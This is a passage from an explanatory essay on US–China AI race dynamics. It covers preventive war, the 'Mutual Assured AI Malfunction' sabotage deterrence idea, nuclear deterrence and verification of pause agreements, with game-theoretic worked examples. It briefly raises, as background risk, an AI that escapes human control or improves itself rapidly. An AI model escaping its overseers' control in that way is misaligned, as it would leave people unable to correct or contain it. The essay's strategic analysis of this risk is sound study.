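Soviet officials suspected that the Americans had hidden their biological weapons programme rather than ended it. The Soviet Union secretly expanded its own, partly through Biopreparat, an organisation founded in the early 1970s that posed as a civilian drug maker. By some estimates, the whole Soviet programme employed about 60,000 people at its height. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people.

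Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he and his colleagues had believed they were competing with a hidden American programme. The historian Raymond Garthoff has argued that American intelligence may have encouraged this belief by passing false reports to Moscow through double agents. In December 1991 Alibek toured American sites with a Soviet delegation and saw that the programme no longer existed. By his account, officials in Moscow still wanted a report saying it did. He defected the next year.

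Alibek's account is good evidence of what people inside the programme believed, but weaker evidence of why their leaders started it. A government that wanted a secret advantage would also have told its scientists that the Americans were cheating. Either way, the belief helped keep scientists working on weapons that their country had promised not to make.

### Is China racing to superintelligence?

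Americans now have to make a similar judgement about China. In *How China Thinks About AI*, Thompson (2026) writes that people in the AI industry often tell him America must slow down before it builds an AI that escapes human control, but that it can't unless China does, and China won't. Many who make this argument admit to him that they are not experts on China.

The case that China is not racing rests on its plans and its spending. AI Plus, the national strategy that Beijing published in August 2025, never mentions AGI or superintelligence, according to Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The strategy focuses on putting AI to use and sets a goal of 90 percent penetration for AI agents and smart devices by 2030, though it is unclear what that figure means. The five-year plan of March 2026 says only that China will "explore development paths" for general AI. The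 government has not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious state project to build AGI would probably need to. In 2025 Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a professor at Cambridge, and Kristy Loke, an independent researcher, wrote in The Wire China that most of Beijing's influential advisers doubted that AGI was close.

The case that China is racing rests more on its companies. The heads of DeepSeek, Zhipu and Alibaba have all said they want to build AGI, and Alibaba has announced a plan to reach superintelligence. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training" and that leaders of Chinese laboratories talk openly about self-improving AI. The Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, describes Chinese developers as "doggedly in pursuit" of American models and thinks they could follow closely if American laboratories reached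 superintelligence.

Some influential Chinese figures also reject calls to slow down. Gao Wen, a member of a national advisory committee on AI, said that development comes first and fears should not hold it back, according to *Китайские эксперты не видят необходимости замедлять развитие ИИ*, a Russian report based on the South China Morning Post. Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, suggested that Chinese developers may need to speed up before they can "feel the risks" that worry Americans, according to The Korea Times' *What happens when Chinese AI goes rogue?* (2026).

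A company may want AGI while its government mainly wants more productive factories, and a country can refuse to slow down without trying to finish first. jacquesthibs has the impression that Chinese companies are starting to take AGI seriously but not superintelligence. *The Manhattan Trap* similarly says that most American politicians want to keep a general lead in technology, which doesn't have to involve a race to superintelligence.

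Some of the evidence that China isn't racing is weaker than it looks. Zhipu had raised only about $2 billion when Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI, but American limits on chip sales leave Chinese companies with less to buy, whatever their ambitions. Published plans can't rule out a secret project, as the Soviet biological weapons programme showed. The sources also overlap, since Ó hÉigeartaigh co-wrote the research behind Transformer's article, and Rendall and colleagues rely partly on his work when they question whether China is racing.

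Even so, the evidence points to Chinese companies trying to catch up and a government that cares more about using AI than about building superintelligence first. This could change quickly. In November 2026 *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's journal of theory, warned that rapidly self-improving AI could threaten human survival. It did not call for a slowdown, and a government that fears superintelligence may decide that it can't let a rival have it first. Several founders of American AI companies reasoned this way.

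Americans may also misjudge how close China is. Qian, a researcher at the think tank GovAI, argues in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that they mistake China's ambitions for achievements and its resources for abilities. For example, China generates about twice as much electricity as America, but industry uses almost two thirds of it, and spare power can't make up for a lack of chips. And of 100 leading Chinese-origin AI researchers at American institutions in 2019, 87 were still at American institutions in 2025, despite the attention paid to scientists who return to China.

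Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead America would have to be before it could slow down, and nobody had a clear answer. If no lead would be enough, better estimates of China's progress will not make America slow down.

### How talk of a race can create one

In 2017 Sam Altman told American intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars from the government to keep up. Transformer reports that one official later concluded this was a sales pitch. In 2024 opponents of a California bill that would have required safety tests said it would "let China take the lead on AI". Companies that want public money or fewer rules can gain from such claims whether or not they are true, which is a good reason to check them.

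Talk of a race can weaken safety even if there is no race. *The Ethics of AI Ethics* (2019), a review of ethical guidelines for AI, argues that the idea of a race makes developers less likely to take precautions or talk to each other. In the assurance game, a developer that is persuaded by such talk that its rival is racing will race too, even if the rival had no plans to.

It can also strengthen the people in the other country who want to go faster. The Trump administration opened its AI Action Plan of July 2025 by declaring that America is in a race for global dominance in AI. At a conference in Shanghai that month, a Chinese participant said this made life very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails, according to Samm Sacks, an American researcher who was there. Beijing has since dismissed some American warnings about AI as "fearmongering" and, according to The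 Korea Times, sees calls for a slowdown as an attempt to hold China back.

Hoje Macau's *Segurança Nacional* (2026) reports a similar complaint from Fu Xiaoqiang, the head of a think tank linked to Chinese intelligence. In November 2026 he accused unnamed countries of using their lead in technology to contain rivals, and he wanted China to depend less on foreign technology. Rhodium Group's *The Real Stakes of the AI Race* describes a "snowball effect", in which American controls on technology lead China to look for ways to pressure America, including over Taiwan. This pattern closely resembles Jervis's spiral and could lead to conflict even if neither side wants one.

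These examples show that American policy has made Chinese officials more suspicious, but not that it has made China try to build superintelligence first. Limits on chip sales have probably mattered more than slogans, because they hurt Chinese companies. America might have imposed those limits without any talk of a race.

Relations improved somewhat in November 2026, when Trump said that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, had agreed to set up "joint guardrails" for AI. China's record of their meeting adds little detail, according to jacquesthibs. Such a promise is weak evidence of good intentions by Kydd's test, because a government determined to race could make it too.

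## When does a race make an attack more likely?

A state that is losing a race can speed up, give up or attack its rival's project. In June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a nuclear reactor near Baghdad, because Israel's government feared that Iraq would use it to make bombs. This was a preventive attack, which a state makes to stop a rival from becoming too strong. A state makes a pre-emptive attack because its rival seems about to strike. Israel's destruction of Egypt's air force in June 1967 is the usual example, although historians disagree about whether Egypt was going to attack.

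In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security*, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues (2025) consider how a race to AGI might lead to war. One of them, Karl Mueller of RAND, thinks preventive attack is the danger most closely tied to the race itself. He adds that international law may allow a pre-emptive war but usually forbids a preventive one.

### When each side fears a surprise attack

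The economist Thomas Schelling explained pre-emption with an example in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A householder with a gun goes downstairs at night and meets a burglar who also has a gun. Neither wants to shoot, but each may shoot because he thinks the other is about to. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack.

Suppose two states are in a crisis. If neither strikes, neither loses anything. A state that strikes first starts a war and loses 40, while a state that waits loses 100 if its rival strikes. Waiting therefore has an expected loss of 100 times the chance that the rival will strike, so striking first looks better once that chance is above 40 percent. The table shows how this threshold changes with the advantage of striking first.

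| Loss from striking first | Loss if the rival strikes first | Striking first looks better if the chance of attack is above |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | Never |
| 80 | 100 | 80% |
| 40 | 100 | 40% |
| 10 | 100 | 10% |

The top row shows crisis stability, in which neither side gains by attacking first in a confrontation. Nuclear powers try to stay near that row by keeping weapons that would survive a surprise attack, such as missiles on submarines. A technology that could find the submarines would move these powers down the table.

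Each side's fear of attack can also increase the other's. In the bottom row, suppose a state thinks there is a 5 percent chance that its rival has decided on war, which is too low to make it strike. But the table applies to the rival too, and the rival might mistake a radar fault for an attack. If that possibility adds 8 percentage points, the chance of an attack rises to 13 percent and striking first looks better. The rival can follow this reasoning too, which gives it a reason to strike even sooner.

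Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to speed up the automation of warfare, leaving leaders less time to find out whether an alarm is false. A weaker state that was falling further behind might even let machines decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Secret hacking is also dangerous because a government could enter a confrontation without knowing that its rival had already got into its military systems, so both sides might expect to win.

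### Why promises may not prevent a preventive war

War is destructive, so two states should usually be able to find a bargain that both prefer to fighting. In *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995), the political scientist James Fearon explained why bargaining can fail when one state is growing stronger. The rising state can offer generous terms today, but it can't bind itself to keep offering them once it is strong enough to take what it wants. Robert Powell developed this idea in *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006), arguing that large, rapid shifts in power make the commitment problem dangerous.

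A simple model shows when a declining state would attack. Two states dispute a prize worth 1 a year, for ever. A war reduces the declining state's payoff by *c* and gives the winner the whole prize from then on. The declining state would win with probability *p* today but only *q* from next year. It values each year at a fraction *d* of the year before, so the whole prize is worth 1/(1 − *d*), which is 10 if *d* is 0.9.

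If the declining state attacks now, it expects *p*/(1 − *d*) − *c*. If it keeps the peace, the most its rival can give it this year is everything, or 1. From next year, the rival will give it only a share that matches its weaker position, *q*, so peace is worth 1 + *dq*/(1 − *d*). War is better if

*p*/(1 − *d*) − *c* > 1 + *dq*/(1 − *d*).

Rearranging gives

*d*/(1 − *d*) × (*p* − *q*) > 1 − *p* + *c*.

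The left side is what the state will lose in future years if it waits. The right side is what it gives up by fighting now, which is the part of this year's stakes it would not expect to win plus the cost of the war.

Suppose *d* is 0.9, the state's chance of winning will fall from 0.5 to 0.05, and the war costs 0.2. The left side is 9 × 0.45, or 4.05, and the right side is 0.7, so the state attacks. It expects 4.8 from war and 1.45 from peace, even though its rival has offered it everything this year.

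A binding promise by the rising state to give the other state just over 48 percent of the stakes every year would have prevented this war. The rising state would also have gained, by avoiding its own war costs. But both sides knew that after the shift it would have no reason to give more than 5 percent.

If the state's chance of winning instead fell by only 5 percentage points a year, it could still fight next year with a 45 percent chance. That option is worth 3.87 today, so the state would accept 93 percent of this year's stakes instead of fighting. Its rival could keep the peace by conceding that share this year and slightly less the next. A race that ends in a sudden leap is therefore more likely to provoke an attack than one in which power shifts gradually.

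### What nuclear weapons change

If the war cost 5 instead of 0.2, the right side of the condition would be 5.5, which is more than 4.05, so the state would not attack. In this example, any cost above 3.55 prevents an attack.

A nuclear war could cost both countries far more than what they were fighting over. Even a state that expected no chance of winning later would keep the peace if war cost more than 4. Preventive war between nuclear powers therefore makes sense in this model only if leaders think they can avoid nuclear retaliation or care much more about the distant future. With *d* at 0.99, for instance, the left side is about 45, and a cost of 5 no longer deters them.

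Leaders may hope to avoid retaliation by attacking on a small scale. Suppose the loss from a nuclear war is 20. Sabotage with a 50 percent chance of keeping the two sides level permanently is worth half of 4.05, or about 2, so a state would gain from it if the chance of causing a nuclear war was below about 10 percent. If successful sabotage only delayed the rival by a year, it would be worth about 0.2, and the state could accept only a 1 percent chance of war. The length of the delay therefore matters as much as whether the attack works.

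### The Manhattan Trap

The racers assume that superintelligence would be militarily decisive. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman also assume that other governments understand this. If so, they argue, an American project could start the kind of war it was meant to deter. China and Russia would see a project close to success as a threat to their survival, especially if superintelligence could stop them from retaliating with nuclear weapons, so they would have to act before the Americans finished it.

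For leaders who fear losing the race to the United States, a full-scale nuclear war would be as bad as defeat. But they might think they could keep an attack on data centres and chip factories limited, particularly if they used hacking or conventional weapons. Katzke and Futerman point out that Americans have given them reasons to worry. In 2024 Amodei wrote that democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority".

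They see three conditions under which a rival would not attack, and doubt that any of them would help the United States:

- The rival might not realise what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race against it.
- The United States might hide its progress. But a project on this scale would need so much power, construction and equipment, and so many researchers, that China would probably notice.
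- The rival might expect to win. But this would require a very close race, with almost no time to spare for safety.

If tight security stops spies from stealing the project's work, rivals have more reason to attack, because they can't keep up by stealing it. Security measures would probably also concentrate the work in fewer places, where a single strike could do more damage. But if spies can steal the work, rivals will keep up and the United States will gain little by racing.

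This argument applies only to people who accept both assumptions. Someone who expects AI to bring only a modest military advantage has less reason to fear an attack, but also less reason to race. The first condition is the easiest to question. A government might race against a rival that has not yet understood the technology, to finish before it does. Katzke and Futerman exclude this possibility by assuming that states want only security.

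Even a rival that understands the stakes might prefer to follow rather than lead. Mueller suggests that China might let Americans do the expensive pioneering work, steal the results, and try to put them to better use. An attack would destroy what China hoped to copy. Chinese leaders might also doubt that Washington could control an AGI that a private company had built.

### Keeping the peace by threatening sabotage

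The threat of attack could also discourage a race. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call their version of this idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War condition in which any nuclear attack would bring devastating retaliation. Dan Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation; Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Alexandr Wang founded the data company Scale AI.

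*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that one state's bid for superintelligence threatens its rivals whether or not it succeeds. If the state loses control of its AI, everybody is in danger. If it keeps control, it can dominate the others. Rivals will therefore threaten to disable the project, first by covertly sabotaging the AI's training and, as a last resort, by bombing its data centres. A state that expects this has little to gain by trying for a monopoly.

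Rivals fear both a loss of control and a safe victory by the leader, so a developer may not be able to reassure them by making its system safer. Suppose a rival counts a loss of control as a harm of 1 and a safe victory by the leader as a harm equal to its enmity. If its enmity is 0.5, evidence that the leader's system is 90 percent safe instead of 60 percent safe lowers the expected harm from 0.70 to 0.55. If its enmity is 1, the expected harm is 1 however safe the system is, so the rival has as much reason to attack a safe project as a dangerous one.

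Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say that MAIM already describes the leading AI powers' position. They cite earlier cases in which governments thought about striking a rival before it grew too strong. In the early 1960s, for example, American officials seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme. The United States did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in October 1964. Leaders may therefore consider a preventive attack and still reject it, even when the target can't yet retaliate with nuclear weapons.

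Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that if such threats worked, each side would slow the other down, which is the opposite of a race's effect. Whether the threats would work depends on what each side can see, whether it knows what would provoke an attack, and whether an attack would stay limited.

### Could a state see the danger in time?

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr doubts that intelligence about a rival's AI would ever be reliable enough to justify starting a war. He and two RAND colleagues, including Mueller, earlier warned that MAIM could produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror", with each side watching the other almost to the point of paranoia.

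Even good intelligence can produce mostly false alarms when the event it is meant to detect is rare. Suppose a rival makes a dash for superintelligence in 2 percent of years, and intelligence agencies detect 90 percent of these dashes but also raise a false alarm in 5 percent of the other years. Nearly three quarters of their alarms would then be false, and a state that attacked after every alarm would usually attack a rival that was not making a dash.

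Hendrycks and colleagues suggest making data centres more transparent, so that states have to guess less. Katzke and Futerman think a superintelligence project would be too big to hide. But a satellite image of a data centre can't show how capable the AI inside is, or how close it is to improving itself without human help. Inspections might show more, and they could also give states an alternative to threats.

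### Would anyone know where the red line is?

Mazarr expects superintelligence to arrive through many small steps, and sooner in some fields than in others, so no single step would call for an attack as clearly as soldiers crossing a border signal an invasion. A state might also move from an apparently harmless stage to a decisive one before its rival could respond.

Hendrycks and colleagues want states to tell each other in advance which actions would bring which responses. They acknowledge that this will be hard, and they class defining the thresholds as a "wicked problem", one that has no clear test of success and needs continual adjustment. They class preparing cyberattacks on data centres as a "tame" technical problem, which implies that they think it is easier than deciding when to attack.

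Mueller notes that a precise red line also has a drawback, because a rival can safely go right up to it, while a vaguer threat might have kept the rival further away. But a vague threat makes a state more likely to cross the line by accident. Miles Brundage, another contributor to the volume by Kreps and colleagues, would base threats on agreed safety and security standards. A state would then face action for breaking a known rule rather than for seeming too successful.

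### Would sabotage stay limited?

Covert sabotage looks safer than bombing because the victim may not know who did it, or even that anyone did. A failed training run could be the work of a foreign agency or the result of a bug. This uncertainty protects the saboteur from retaliation, but it also makes sabotage less useful as a threat, because a developer that blames a bug will fix it and carry on.

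Small attacks may also achieve little. The American AI industry has many sites, and Mazarr argues that neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI targets on the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. He therefore finds the threat hard to believe. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum expect covert sabotage to get harder as surveillance and computer security improve. If sabotage became impossible, only the threat of missile strikes would remain, which they consider dangerously unstable.

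Retaliation in kind may not deter a state that is behind. If that state destroys the leader's data centres and loses its own in return, it has given up the weaker programme to remove the stronger one. Mueller compares this to trading a rook for an opponent's queen. To deter the attack, the leader would have to threaten something worse, which would carry a greater risk of war.

Hendrycks and colleagues propose placing data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people, and present missile strikes as a last resort. These measures would limit the damage from an attack, but may also make states more willing to launch one. Mueller notes that states sometimes do the reverse, placing likely targets near civilians so that an enemy expects an attack to escalate.

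MAIM also requires each side's projects to stay vulnerable, but governments and companies have good reasons to protect them. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves want developers to protect their models from theft. This protection would not stop a missile, but it would probably make hacking harder and so remove one of the milder forms of attack.

Their broadest answer to such doubts is that states will behave this way whether or not anyone recommends it. In a passage that Mazarr quotes, they write that "states will not sit by quietly" if a rival races towards a monopoly. On this view, the choice is whether states agree on limits to their threats.

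Mazarr replies that neither side seems to be thinking this way yet. American officials assume they can stay ahead, while Chinese experts do not expect to fall decisively behind at any particular moment. He recommends that both countries watch each other closely, keep up in AI, and promise not to attack each other's AI programmes. He also wants them to spread out and protect their data centres, and to prepare their societies for AI-assisted attacks.

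A state could easily make such a promise and then break it, but strong defences work even against a rival that lies. They would also protect a state that did try for a monopoly, and Mazarr's main remedy against such a state is to avoid falling far behind it. His plan therefore suits a world in which AI advances gradually. Hendrycks and colleagues worry more about a sudden leap, which is also when the earlier model predicts preventive war.

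Sarah Kreps argues that a faster and more open race might be safer, because states are most likely to miscalculate during a long period in which nobody knows how close anyone is to AGI. Brundage replies that speed itself causes accidents and makes developers cut corners. Kreps's argument also depends on the race being open, and a state that fears attack has a strong reason to hide its progress.

### Could AI defeat nuclear deterrence?

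In his chapter of the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon rejects the assumption behind much of this debate that superintelligence could leave a nuclear power defenceless. Fearon, who had described the commitment problem 30 years earlier, argues that AI could overturn nuclear deterrence only if it made possible either an attack that destroyed all of a rival's nuclear weapons or an almost perfect defence against them.

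An attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden stores at almost the same moment. If the attacker had a 99.9 percent chance of destroying each of 300 weapons, and each attempt succeeded or failed independently, there would still be a 26 percent chance that at least one weapon survived. The attacker could not be sure of the 99.9 percent either, because nobody can rehearse such an attack in realistic conditions. The defender could also add decoys, or move its submarines into large lakes where enemy ships can't follow.

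Hacking could disable many nuclear weapons at once, but Fearon expects the effect to be temporary, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government. States can also isolate their nuclear systems more thoroughly from outside networks. Even a perfect missile shield would not fully protect the attacker from retaliation, because the enemy could smuggle bombs into the attacker's country or send them to its ports in underwater drones.

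If Fearon is right, losing an AI race would be much less dangerous for a nuclear power. North Korea has 7 percent as many people as the United States and a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons make it very hard to invade. In the earlier model, the loser's chance of getting its way might fall from 0.5 to 0.4 rather than to 0.05. The left side of the condition would then be only 0.9, and a preventive war that cost more than 0.4 would not be worth fighting.

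Hendrycks and colleagues think AI might make submarines detectable, locate every mobile launcher, or provide an effective missile defence. They also describe weapons that would leave a rival's nuclear forces intact, such as a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck its power grid and other infrastructure. Fearon answers that a nuclear state could resist coercion by threatening to escalate. This threat is believable when the state's survival is at stake, but less so when the state is gradually losing money or influence.

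Fearon grants that his argument would fail if AI could control people's minds. He also doubts that anyone can usefully define an intelligence far beyond our own. Rendall and colleagues reply that a danger isn't unlikely just because it is hard to imagine. They compare people wondering whether superintelligence could disarm a nuclear power to gorillas wondering how humans might defeat them. Fearon's argument is therefore less convincing for superintelligence than for AI that is somewhat better than people at military planning.

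Leaders will act on their beliefs about what AI can do, and those beliefs may be wrong. Fearon thinks a planned first strike is unlikely even if AI improves the odds of success, because the attacker could never be confident of succeeding. He worries more that in a severe crisis each side will fear an attack by the other, and he recommends making nuclear forces harder to destroy. Mueller advises a country that is ahead not to exaggerate what AGI will do for its armed forces. But he concedes that AI companies, which exaggerate to attract investors, influence what people believe more than governments do.

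### Would America or China start a war over AI?

Rendall and colleagues (October 2026) give several reasons to doubt that a state would attack a rival to stop it from building superintelligence. Politicians may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction until they see it. Cyberattacks might not stop the rival's programme, and bombing data centres would mean attacking a nuclear power over work that looked harmless.

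But they don't rule it out. In the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, the United States risked nuclear war to get Soviet missiles removed from Cuba. Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk to keep a rival from gaining a decisive advantage, especially if the rival's AI was visibly improving itself rapidly.

Their first reason for doubt may not last, because *Qiushi*'s warning about self-improving AI suggests that some people in Beijing already take the idea seriously. Leaders who believe such warnings have more reason to negotiate, but also more reason to consider an attack if negotiations fail. The other reasons would hold even if leaders believed the warnings, and the most important is still the risk of nuclear retaliation.

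War could also start over Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips and is claimed by China as its territory. Rendall and colleagues expect an AI race to make a crisis over the island more likely to turn into a war. Mueller notes that if America and China fought over Taiwan, either might attack the other's AI industry to weaken its economy or armed forces, even if AI had not caused the war.

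## How does verification change the incentive to race?

A state that can check whether its rival is keeping an agreement has less reason to race or attack out of fear. The rival also has less reason to cheat, because cheating helps it only if it goes unnoticed for long enough. But some developers would keep racing even if they knew that everyone else had stopped, and inspections can create new dangers.

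### The compliance test

Cheating on an agreement brings a gain if nobody detects it and a loss if somebody does. If *q* is the chance of detection, a developer complies when

(1 − *q*) × gain < *q* × loss.

In the prisoner's dilemma from the first section, two developers who both pace score 50 each, one who races alone scores 62, and two who both race score 35 each. Suppose they agree to pace, and each will start racing as soon as it catches the other cheating. Cheating then gains 12 points if undetected and loses 15 if detected, so it is worthwhile on average only if inspectors catch less than about 44 percent of cheats. If inspectors catch 30 percent, the expected gain is 8.4 and the expected loss is 4.5, so both developers cheat. If inspectors catch 60 percent, the expected gain is 4.8 and the expected loss is 9, so both comply.

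Where the line falls depends on how confident a developer is in its own safety. In the original example, a developer that races and wins causes a disaster 15 percent of the time. The next table varies the developer's belief about its own risk and keeps its estimate of its rival's risk at 15 percent.

| Developer's estimate of its own risk when racing | Gain if undetected | Loss if caught | Chance of detection needed |
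|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6 | 18.75 | 24% |
| 15% | 12 | 15 | 44% |
| 10% | 18 | 11.25 | 62% |
| 5% | 24 | 7.5 | 76% |
| 0% | 30 | 3.75 | 89% |

A developer that is confident its technology is safe expects to gain more from breaking an agreement and winning the race, and to lose less if the agreement collapses. The most confident developers are therefore the hardest to hold to an agreement, whether or not their confidence is justified.

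### When no inspection would help

If the developer in the last row also believed that its rival's system was perfectly safe, it would expect 50 points from an open race, the same as from the agreement. It would then lose nothing by getting caught, so no inspection could give it a reason to comply.

A player in a prisoner's dilemma also prefers to race while its rival holds back. Verification can still restrain that player, but only because the rival can detect this and race too. If the rival could not or would not respond, a player caught racing would again lose nothing.

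*Racing to Ruin* removes the threat of a response by assuming that a firm can never restart development once it stops. In its model, two firms advance at the same speed until they stop. Each earns more as its own technology improves and less as its rival's does. The danger depends on the more advanced of the two technologies and ends only when both firms have stopped. Both then keep earning from what they have already built.

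Early in such a race, a firm would keep developing even if its rival had stopped for good, because the extra profit outweighs the danger. Even perfect knowledge of the rival would therefore not change the firm's decision. Later, the danger becomes great enough that each firm would rather stop, provided that the other stops too. Fudenberg and Koh treat this point as an upper limit on how far the technology will advance.

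In one example, a firm whose rival never got started would stop when the chance of disaster reached about 35 percent per period. Two evenly matched firms can continue until it reaches 55 percent, because each also profits by taking customers from the other. If each firm sees immediately when the other stops, neither continues past 55 percent, because a firm that stops there knows its rival will notice at once and then want to stop too.

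### Why each firm wants the other to stop first

News that a firm has stopped may take time to reach its rival. Until it does, the firm that stopped loses ground while the danger continues. Fudenberg and Koh give an example in which two level firms have already reached the ceiling, and each period of racing carries a 63 percent chance of disaster. Measured in units of current profit, stopping together is worth 10 to each firm and racing for ever is worth 1.18. Their formulas give these values when one firm stops first and the other follows on hearing the news:

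| Average detection lag, in periods | Value of stopping first | Value of stopping second |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.07 | 2.31 |
| 10 | 1.38 | 2.86 |
| 1 | 4.68 | 6.88 |
| 0.1 | 8.90 | 9.53 |

The second firm does better in every row, because it keeps improving its product until it learns that the first has stopped. Each firm therefore waits for the other to stop first, a situation game theorists call a war of attrition.

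If a firm takes 20 periods to detect that its rival has stopped, stopping first is worth less than racing forever. Two firms that expect each other to keep racing will then never stop, and a disaster is certain. The threshold in this example is a lag of 15 periods, below which the firms always stop eventually. Detection this slow is enough only because stopping together is worth more than eight times as much as racing.

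The firms may still go past the ceiling while each waits for the other. With a lag of 0.1, each firm loses about 7 units of value per period while it waits, and going second is worth only 0.63 more than going first, so a firm will hold out only if it expects its rival to give in within roughly a tenth of a period. Fudenberg and Koh prove that when detection is fast enough, the expected overshoot has an upper bound roughly proportional to the lag, so halving the lag roughly halves that bound.

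### When faster detection does harm

A firm may also fear that its rival will never stop, however dangerous the race becomes. Fudenberg and Koh call such a rival "crazy", and measure trust by how likely each firm thinks it is that the other is rational.

If the average lag is two periods and the other numbers stay the same, every equilibrium is a race that ends in disaster when trust is below about 9 percent. Between 9 and 17 percent, two rational firms may stop together or race forever, depending on what they expect of each other. Above 17 percent, it is no longer an equilibrium for both firms to plan never to stop. Some risk of an endless race remains, but if each firm thinks there is a 50 percent chance that the other is rational, the chance that two rational firms never stop is at most about 4 percent.

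Faster detection has two opposite effects on the incentive to stop. A firm that stops first can expect a rational rival to follow sooner, which makes stopping first more attractive. But faster detection also means that a firm loses less by racing until it sees proof that its rival has stopped. The next table applies the formulas to firms with 8 percent trust. The value of racing forever is 1.18 throughout the table.

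| Average lag, in periods | Stop now, expecting a rational rival to stop now too | Keep racing until news that the rival has stopped | Stop first, expecting a rational rival to follow |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 1.51 | 1.42 | 0.86 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 |
| 0.25 | 1.51 | 1.82 | 1.31 |

With a lag of four periods, the firms can agree to stop together, because waiting for proof is worth less than stopping. With a lag of one period, each firm would rather wait for proof, and neither will stop first, because that is worth less than racing forever. The race therefore continues. With a lag of a quarter of a period, stopping first is worth more than racing forever, and restraint becomes possible again. At this level of trust, restraint fails when the average lag is between about 0.6 and 2.3 periods.

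Modest improvements in intelligence can destroy an agreement by speeding up detection, but with these numbers, this happens only if trust is between about 7 and 12 percent. Above that range, faster detection only helps. Below about 5 percent, even instant detection can't stop the race.

Real developers can also restart, as OpenAI did in August 2026, so stopping first is less risky for them than for these firms. They can also punish a cheat by restarting. But inspections may reveal how close a race is as well as whether it has stopped, and Emery-Xu and colleagues found that this kind of knowledge can raise the risk of disaster.

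### How long does a country have to respond?

Verification can sustain an agreement only if the parties can detect cheating and respond before the cheater's lead becomes decisive. In Fudenberg and Koh's other model, in which firms can speed up again, an agreement can survive a longer delay in detection when the danger is greater.

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) calculates this time limit for a 36-month pause between two countries, one of which is six months behind the other. In the model, both countries stop making AI more capable but continue their safety research. The AI Futures Project has proposed a longer pause for the United States and China, from 2035 to 2040.

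Suppose the leader pauses but the follower secretly continues. At first the follower advances mostly by picking up the leader's methods, which economists call diffusion. As it gets closer to the leader, it has less to learn and must rely more on its own research. If *u* is the ratio of diffusion to own research when the leader halts, and research speed stays constant, the follower needs (1 + *u*) ln(1 + *u*)/*u* times the original lead to catch up. If *u* is 3.9, diffusion provides 80 percent of the follower's progress at the time of the halt, and a six-month gap takes 12 months to close. If all its progress came from its own research, the same gap would take six months to close.

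The leader therefore has 12 months at the start of the pause to discover a breakout and restart its own programme. But both countries' computing power keeps growing during the pause, doubling every six months in Gan's model, so a secret programme that starts later has more computing power and catches up sooner. By month 12 of the pause, the follower needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and by month 24 only 5.7, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. A rule that inspectors must find any breakout within a year would therefore work only at the start of the pause.

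### What inspectors must find, and what they cost

Gan assigns each country a payoff of 2.5 for mutual restraint, 3.2 for a breakout that the other country doesn't answer in time, and 1.0 for an open race. A country that cheats therefore gains 0.7 if it isn't caught in time and loses 1.5 if it is. To deter cheating under the compliance test, inspectors need at least a 32 percent chance of catching it in time.

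If inspectors find a secret programme at a steady average rate of *m* a month, their chance of finding it within *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). When the follower needs 12 months to catch up, inspectors who take 31 months on average to find a programme have a 32 percent chance of finding it in time. When the follower needs only six months, they must work twice as fast to have the same chance. Each country pays for this monitoring out of its gains from the agreement, so faster monitoring eventually costs more than the agreement is worth.

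| Month of the pause | Months the follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring | Value of the pause after that cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

In the baseline example, the agreement stops holding at month 18.9, when the follower needs 6.9 months to catch up. After that, each country prefers an open race, worth 1.0, to paying for the inspections that would prevent one.

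The two countries can extend the agreement by also promising to do the same amount of safety research and letting inspectors check. Gan estimates that this would lower the risk of catastrophe during the pause by about a third. A safer pause is worth more to both countries, so they are less tempted to cheat and will pay more for monitoring. The agreement then lasts until month 25.5.

Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8. By then, a new breakout could not succeed before the pause's scheduled end, so Gan's test no longer applies. Doubling the cost prevents the agreement from starting. If the leader needs two months to restart its programme, the baseline agreement ends at month 10.9 instead of 18.9.

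### How much depends on Gan's assumptions

Gan chose the values that governments place on each outcome, the risks of catastrophe behind those values, and the cost of monitoring. These choices are not based on evidence. The six-month lead and the 12-month catch-up time come from the AI Futures Project's judgement, and Gan fitted the rate of diffusion to them. Gan also assumed that computing power doubles every six months. If it doubled every three months, the baseline agreement would end at month 10.9.

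The figures in months are therefore illustrative. The finding that the time limit shrinks is more robust, because it follows from the growth of computing power during the pause and appears in every variation where the countries have any time to respond. In this model, an agreement that also froze each country's stock of computing power would keep the time limit from shrinking.

A pause cannot last as long between countries that are more evenly matched. A follower with as much computing power as the leader, but six months behind, would catch up 4.4 months into the pause. At the baseline cost of monitoring, no agreement could begin. If the two were also equal in capability, any secret progress would immediately put the cheat ahead, so an agreement could hold only if a small lead was not decisive. If a decisive lead took 12 months of full-speed progress, the agreement would last until month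 12.4.

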